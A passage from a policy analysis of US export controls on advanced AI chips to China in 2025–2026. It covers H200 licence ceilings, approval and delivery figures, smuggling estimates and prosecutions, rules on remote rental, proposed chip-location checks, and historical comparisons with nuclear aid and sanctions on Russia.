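The testing requirement also lets the US government collect a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CNAS suggests that sending the chips through an American laboratory may have been a way around that ban. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion.

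### How large the ceiling was

BIS did not publish the ceiling as a number of chips, so analysts had to estimate it from American sales. CNAS started with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. It judged that about 2 million were H200s and that 85 per cent of those, or 1.7 million, had gone to American users. The ceiling is half of American sales, which gives 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's MI325X brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

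In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the former US official Chris McGuire reached a higher ceiling of 1 million by taking 2 million as the number of H200s sold in the United States alone. IAPS rounded the CNAS estimate to 900,000. The three figures confirm one another less than they seem to, because IAPS borrowed its number and the other two differ mainly over whether the 2 million includes foreign buyers. The 85 per cent is also a rough proxy, drawn from data on where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025 rather than from Nvidia's sales records.

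Even the lowest estimate is 17 times the default cap that the diffusion rule had set for countries such as India. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the ceiling was more than twice a year's domestic output. That production figure is an average of two very different forecasts, 300,000 and 700,000 Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, gave a range of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year. At those rates, 900,000 chips would equal one and a half to four years of Chinese production.

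According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, 280,000 H200s would have given the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. With 100,000 of the chips, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

The ceiling also rises over time, because it counts all American sales since the chip's launch. It goes up by one chip for every two more that American customers buy, and it never falls, even if those customers scrap their old machines. IAPS expected it to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off as Americans moved to newer models. A year at that early pace would have brought the ceiling to 1.5 million chips. CNAS thought American sales of the H200 had mostly levelled off already.

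Unlike the diffusion rule's fixed caps, a cap set as a share of American sales does not get relatively tighter over time, at least for the same chip model. This matters most if officials apply the formula to newer chips, which American companies are buying in far greater numbers. McGuire calculated that a cap of half of American GB300 sales could allow China 2.5 million chips, with more than nine times the combined TPP of a million H200s.

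The formula leaves out both countries' other computing power. American companies own millions of newer chips that China cannot buy, so the limit of half as many H200s for China understates the American lead. CNAS accepted that the lead would widen if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. But the formula also leaves out the chips China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad.

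### Can BIS enforce the conditions?

Exporters may find the certification on American supply the hardest to give honestly. CNAS notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Both chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which was scarce too. SK Hynix, which makes about 60 per cent of it, had sold out through 2026. Almost any H200 made for China could therefore displace a chip that an American customer wanted. McGuire concluded that BIS would block most or all exports if it applied this condition faithfully.

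BIS would struggle to prove such a certification false. IAPS notes that a chip factory has no reason to report how it divides its capacity, although an American customer has reason to complain if an order arrives late.

The effect of the conditions on use depends on what buyers do inside China, where they could move chips to another company or rent them to one. BIS expects Chinese cloud companies to screen out the military, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services. Civilian and military suppliers are also hard to tell apart. CNAS cites a Georgetown University study that found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

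BIS has little leverage after delivery. The H200 has no remote off-switch, and IAPS argues that a buyer who has just received several hundred thousand chips will have little fear of losing the next order. The buyer would have more to lose if its allowance arrived in instalments rather than all at once, but the rule does not require this. CNAS suggested requiring chips to report their location, and Nvidia has reportedly developed some of the technology for this. Like a site visit, a location report would not show how a customer was using the chips.

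Even with perfect compliance, imported chips could free Chinese ones for military work, as with the British computers at Serpukhov.

Some terms are much easier to enforce. The laboratory tests take place in the United States. BIS can check the 50 per cent limit without China's help, because Nvidia's records should show how many H200s it has sold in the United States, and licensed chips bound for China pass through American customs. The lists of remote users could also be useful to BIS even if it cannot verify every name. The critics are therefore persuasive about end use but less so about quantity.

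### The case for selling

BIS said the conditions would keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The administration also argued that earlier restrictions had ceded ground to Chinese competitors, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Selling an older chip could earn money for Nvidia and take customers from Huawei, while Nvidia's best products stayed out of China. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, though critical, described the decision as an attempt at such a compromise.

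Some outside analysts agreed with parts of this case. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips even if they were worse, so the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". It also noted that Nvidia had released the Hopper design in 2022 and had since moved to newer designs.

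China's later actions supported ITIF's account of Chinese aims but weakened the commercial argument for the policy. The Chinese government continued to prefer domestic chips after the United States lifted its ban. Offering H200s cannot take many customers from Huawei if Chinese officials decide how many each company may import.

### From 3.4 million requests to a few small deliveries

BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That was 26 per cent of the 3.4 million chips that exporters had requested, a total reported in the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee published the licence records on 19 November 2026, using a power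 to release confidential export data.

The committee singled out four approved buyers: Tencent and its subsidiaries (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), figures that Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reported. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. McGuire said the approvals cast doubt on whether there had been any serious security review. The committee added that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application, and that Nvidia's applications named two firms the committee's chairman suspected of being fronts for smugglers. Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

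These records help to explain why some press reports gave a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer and others 100,000. The approved amounts varied by buyer. Alibaba's approval was for exactly 75,000 chips, Tencent's for twice that, and Baidu's for far fewer. If BIS approved ten buyers, as Reuters reported, the other six averaged about 100,000 each. The higher figure could also reflect approvals after May, which the records do not cover.

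The records listed the approved chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exporters had still sent very few H200s to China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

By then the main obstacle was in China. In January Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS thought this vagueness might be useful to the Chinese government, which could tighten or loosen the restrictions without publishing a rule.

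China started to let some chips in that summer. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy a limited number, with applications stating how many they wanted and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought officials wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training models without giving up on self-sufficiency. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August.

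The August reports also said that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese officials wanted the chips kept off the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, but let companies use them in Hong Kong, according to *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, from the Hong Kong site now財經, which relays the Financial Times. The American rule, by contrast, favoured users in China and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese data centres in other countries. Hong Kong was acceptable to both governments because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it lacked the data centres, and possibly the electricity, for so many chips.

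In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, roughly two-thirds of the approved number had already left American territory. Most must have arrived after Kessler's testimony in July, unless he was not counting chips in storage.

Nvidia then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang returned as chief executive later that month and still defended licensed sales. He argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers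 Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported on 2 December. As Congress continued to investigate, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December and authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

### Why so few chips reached the mainland

The number of chips that reach a buyer cannot exceed the smallest of several quantities: what the buyer wants, what each government allows and what the supplier will ship. The available figures for China are of uneven quality, but the differences between them are large:

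| Quantity | Chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters' requests to BIS by May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Chinese companies' reported H200 orders by January 2026 | 2 million |
| Estimated American ceiling in January 2026 | 850,000 to 1 million |
| BIS approvals by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Reported Chinese limit on imports, July 2026 | Perhaps under 200,000 |
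| Rough sales from late July to late October 2026 | 80,000 |

The last figure comes from dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion by $30,000, the price per chip implied by the IAPS estimate of tariff revenue. It could be far off, since the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper products. But it fits the Reuters report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. It also suggests that Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter, because 600,000 chips at that price would have brought in about $18 billion.

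The American ceiling did not cause the low deliveries, because BIS had approved about 11 times as many chips as Nvidia seems to have sold in its best quarter under the policy. The ceiling may, however, have limited the approvals. Exporters applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868, which is within about 1 per cent of the 890,000 that CNAS had estimated in January as the ceiling for the H200 and MI325X together. This could be a coincidence, since the CNAS estimate was rough and BIS may have refused or postponed applications for other reasons. The 3.4 million may also overstate demand if several sellers applied to supply the same buyer.

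American conditions explain some of the delay before the summer. Nvidia says the review took more than six months, and the tariff made the chips more expensive. But almost no chips had been delivered by mid-July under licences that BIS had approved by May.

China's restrictions explain most of the shortfall from then until October. Tencent had American permission for 150,000 chips and received about 10,000 on the mainland. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because the Chinese government had not authorised the imports. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping explains the shortfall after October. The company may have stopped because it could not deliver the chips it already had, because Congress was investigating it, or because it had better uses for its factory capacity.

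This case is therefore poor evidence on whether a 50 per cent limit would hold back Chinese AI development. China's own restrictions were tighter, so Chinese companies would probably have received about as many H200s by November if the American ceiling had been twice as high. A complete American ban might have reduced deliveries, but at most by the number that China let in. The conditions on military use and remote access have hardly been tested either, because so few of the chips are running in Chinese data centres.

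That could change quickly if China opened its border. The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and those going to a buyer named on the licence might need no further American approval. BIS could still refuse new licences, but it would have lost much of its leverage over the buyers before learning whether they kept their promises.

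## Diversion, resale and remote use of AI chips

Licensed H200 sales have so far added little to China's computing power. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that only about 40,000 of the chips had entered the mainland since the United States allowed the sales. Chinese companies have obtained far more American chips from smugglers, and have also rented computing power abroad. Grunewald thinks these two sources probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

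### How many chips smugglers have moved

Analysts usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. A chip's H100-equivalent is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory.

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled share could be as low as a fifth or as high as 57 per cent.

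Epoch AI estimated the total number of AI chips smuggled into China using evidence from both the export and import sides. On the export side, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

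At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so reporters could find sellers fairly easily. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. But sales per seller are mostly guesswork, and Epoch AI's range runs from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The method could also count a chip twice if one seller passed it to another.

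The estimate from the export end depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and officials had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it, most likely about 25 per cent. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI based its 25 per cent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

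Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips on the list. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Nvidia has since said it found almost all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If that is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000.

Other estimates are somewhat lower:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
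|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

All three estimates have very wide ranges and are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers had moved more of Nvidia's newest chips. For its own estimate, CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

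Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as recording goods under different categories.

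The comparison also leaves out chips that went through other countries or that smugglers declared as something else. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia announced the interception in October 2026. The shippers had declared the servers as electrical components. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025.

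*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips to their buyers, including universities. Such records are good evidence that particular institutions obtained chips, but private companies that buy quietly are unlikely to appear in them.

None of these totals covers 2026. Epoch AI thought smuggling might have slowed after investigators disrupted several large operations, but it could not tell. Its estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

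### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. They allege that the defendants directed about $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the total reached China.

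The intermediary made the sales look like ordinary exports to a country that could legally buy the chips. Press reports identify the intermediary as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Prosecutors say the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. As with Hempel's 15-ton order of heavy water, the size of the purchase should have prompted questions.

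BIS eventually stopped shipments to the intermediary, but the public learned of the case only much later, from the indictment. The defendants had allegedly put out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. The charges are unproven, and a court may reject some of them.

The Hao Global case has firmer evidence than the Super Micro allegations, which involve about 80 times as much computing power. In a plea deal in the Hao Global case, the parties accepted that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China.

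Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI lists the alleged quantity as about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million.

The Megaspeed case is harder to assess. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025 Nvidia audited it at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified substantially all of the chips, but it did not publish a count for those sites. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the US Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

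The news site The Information has also reported that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half of Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025, but the 240,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and it is unclear how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

### Nvidia's defence

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated"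 supply chain. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

Huang could be right on both points. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, who sell to smaller resellers. US law generally holds Nvidia responsible for what a reseller does only if Nvidia knew that the reseller planned to break the rules. But a company that sees warning signs has to investigate them, and it cannot protect itself by avoiding the information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains these rules. Nvidia's legal responsibility therefore depends on how much it knew about customers such as Megaspeed, and when.

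Senators from both parties were sceptical. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about his chip sales (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). President Trump publicly supported Huang, but senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing members of Nvidia's board, according to Mollman and Feldman.

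BIS treats diversion as a problem of countries as well as individual firms. Besides the new licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, its November 2026 rule includes a threat of import restrictions and tighter export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents computing power can use AI chips without taking delivery of them. It sends its data and programs to a data centre, where the chips train or run the model, and gets the results back as files. It doesn't need a fast network connection, because people can carry the data there. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

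When a Chinese company rents chips remotely, the chips stay outside China, where their owner can cut off access and a foreign government can inspect the data centre. Smuggling chips into China gives the company more lasting control over them. But a company can keep using a model it has finished training on rented chips, even after it loses access to the chips.

Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was based in China, but ownership could be hard to judge. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

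BIS guidance in May 2026 addressed Chinese companies that set up subsidiaries abroad to acquire chips. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs an American licence to receive advanced chips, even if they never leave Malaysia. However, the same subsidiary could still rent chips from an unrelated Singaporean firm.

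Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was studying how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. BIS then issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

The rule requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. On the assumptions used earlier for the diffusion rule, a customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to train a model using 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore lets a data centre serve small Chinese customers without a licence, but not a customer training a very large model at a single site. BIS reviews applications to exceed the threshold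 case by case.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If an operator bought chips for Malaysian clients and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese clients, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not the chips' first buyer. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres as one when they share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators, much as the heavy water buyers split their orders. This would be awkward for training one large model but workable for serving many users at once.

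Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption will be hard to enforce, since the same chips can be switched from running a recommendation system to training a language model. Data centre operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which could be difficult when a customer's background is as tangled as Megaspeed's.

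The rule's effect on Chinese AI companies cannot be measured yet, because data centres that already served them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions", so operators that expect to buy more Nvidia chips have more reason to comply than those that already have all they want. The rule has already caused a legal dispute, because BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

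Enforcement will depend partly on politics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS has to administer it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compared strict enforcement with a more transactional approach to China and thought a middle path more likely. Under case-by-case review, BIS could take any of these approaches without changing the rule.

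### Checking where the chips are

Export controls on AI chips assume that someone can confirm where the chips are and who uses them, but the controls do not themselves provide a way to do this, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out. Avellar and Grunewald reviewed checks that could be working within about a year. The main ones differ in what they can establish and in whose honesty they depend on:

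| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping and inventory records | Whether the paperwork matches the licence | Low, and software can do much of the work | Buyers, resellers and carriers |
| Reports to BIS | What a company says it has and who uses it | Staff time for the company and BIS | The company |
| Site visit | Whether machines were there that day | Travel and skilled inspectors | The inspectors |
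| Live video inspection | The same, with less certainty | Less than a visit | Whoever controls the cameras |
| Short-notice return of selected chips | Whether the buyer still has them nearby | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | The staff who examine them |
| Signal delay | Whether a working chip is near a known server | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | The chipmaker and whoever runs the servers |

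Record-keeping is the cheapest check to start with, and the other checks depend on it. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips at a site learns little without knowing how many should be there. BIS already holds licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies shipped, not what a data centre has now. For data centres with a special approval, BIS has required inventory logs and reports twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring other buyers to keep such records too. They rate document checks as weak on their own, because a seller can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

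Site visits are more reliable, but the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why inspectors need to do more than read labels. They could switch a machine on and verify its chips' identity using a built-in cryptographic key. BIS is short of the time and expertise this takes. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it under-resourced. They propose letting accredited private auditors do some of the work. Auditors would need some protection from commercial pressure, particularly if the companies they inspected also paid them.

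BIS could also choose a few chips at random by serial number and ask the buyer to send them to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, a random request for 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only one in a hundred were missing, the chance would be 18 per cent. The disruption should be modest, since data centres already remove faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and it does not have one.

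Measuring signal delay would allow much more frequent checks. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

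A slow answer is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone steals a chip's key or takes over one of the servers. A chip has to be running and connected to answer, so the method could not locate the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, or chips that disappeared between the factory and the data centre.

Even so, the method looks cheap. The highest estimate of its annual cost, $12.5 million, is about the value of the one shipment that Malaysia intercepted. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Nvidia's software would measure the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and would reportedly start with Blackwell chips. However, it is optional, and a buyer who plans to divert chips is unlikely to turn it on.

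The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The techniques used must be "feasible and appropriate", which could include signal delay, but the bill does not prescribe it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald described it that September.

### Checking who uses them

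A chip can stay in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a Chinese military supplier rents it. Checks on remote use therefore rely mostly on cloud companies, which have to identify their customers and already record, for billing, which chips each customer rents and for how long. The H200 rule similarly requires exporters to list intended remote users. Ansari thinks the billing records could be used for checks now, but each company sees only its own customers, so nobody would automatically notice one firm renting from five providers under different names.

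Cloud companies could also try to work out what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and how hard the chips are working, without reading the customer's data. In tests under cooperative conditions, software using such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It also detects training in general, so it could not distinguish a civilian model from a military one.

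A more ambitious proposal is to build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip to count its calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has similar counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

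## What separated limits that held from limits that failed

Famous cases such as Hempel's heavy water are a poor guide to how export limits usually perform, because scandals leave far more records than licences that nobody broke. Studies of many transactions partly avoid this problem. The broadest cover nuclear aid since 1950, trade with Russia since 2022 and American checks on exported goods.

### Civilian nuclear aid and weapons programmes

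*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) draws on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that the aid trains engineers and makes a bomb cheaper, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

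In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of help, "sensitive" assistance, in which a government transfers weapon designs, weapons-grade material or fuel-cycle facilities, such as plants that separate plutonium. He found that these transfers strongly influenced which countries acquired nuclear weapons. His result supports strict limits on a short list of items. Fuhrmann's result is more worrying for suppliers because it implies that ordinary reactors and training also carry some risk.

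The main dissent is Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller counted more than 15 countries that had sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme when they began seeking weapons. He argued that energy programmes attract foreign monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

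CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial*, a campaigning article, objected that countries with nuclear energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. Both claims can be true, because most countries have no nuclear power. For example, if five of 30 countries with energy programmes and ten of 120 countries without them sought weapons, the rates would be 17 and 8 per cent.

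All these studies are hard to interpret because suppliers choose their buyers. In separate work, Fuhrmann argued that governments give civilian nuclear aid to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that governments are more likely to give sensitive help when it would constrain an enemy. A country with a dangerous neighbour is therefore likely both to receive aid and to seek the bomb, even if the aid has no effect. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to ask for a reactor. The bias could also run the other way, because suppliers may refuse the buyers they trust least. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, such as past wars, but not for everything a supplier knew about its buyer.

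The studies mainly compare countries by how much aid or nuclear industry they had, so they provide little evidence on whether strict conditions work better than lax ones. Miller's explanation is relevant because it depends on the buyer continuing to need foreign suppliers. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, he warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry was weakening this form of pressure. India's experience at Tarapur, where other countries took over the fuel supply, supports his warning.

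### Controlled goods reaching Russia

The data on trade with Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are much better. This trade is also a hard test of export controls, because the war increased Russia's need for many of the goods that Western governments stopped selling. The controls were mostly bans rather than licence ceilings, but both depend on stopping resale through other countries.

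*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records with a hand-built list of export bans by 35 countries. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Because governments banned different products at different times, the paper can compare trade in the same product from a country that had banned it and a country that had not. This removes much of the effect of the war itself, such as a sudden need for more electronics.

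Russian imports covered by a ban fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports, and by nearly 72 per cent at the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150 per cent. Almost all of this increase was rerouting, according to an analysis of Russian customs forms, which record both where a shipment came from and where the goods originated. About two-thirds of it consisted of goods from countries that had imposed bans. Rerouting made up for only about half of the loss, and total imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent.

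Unrecorded smuggling could have made that fall look larger than it was, but Russian companies' financial accounts suggest the shortage was real. Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent.

Estimates for military goods differ more. The KSE Institute (2024), a research centre in Kyiv, calculated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, found that such imports had almost returned to their pre-war level. But Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that imports of 50 types of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half for an extended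 period.

Hilgenstock co-wrote both papers, and much of the disagreement between them probably comes from the data. The earlier KSE estimate used records of individual transactions, which became incomplete after 2023. The later one adds up the exports to Russia that other countries reported. The KSE Institute (2026) acknowledged that this almost certainly misses some trade, partly because countries under Western pressure have reason to hide it. The actual fall was therefore probably smaller than the estimate of more than half.

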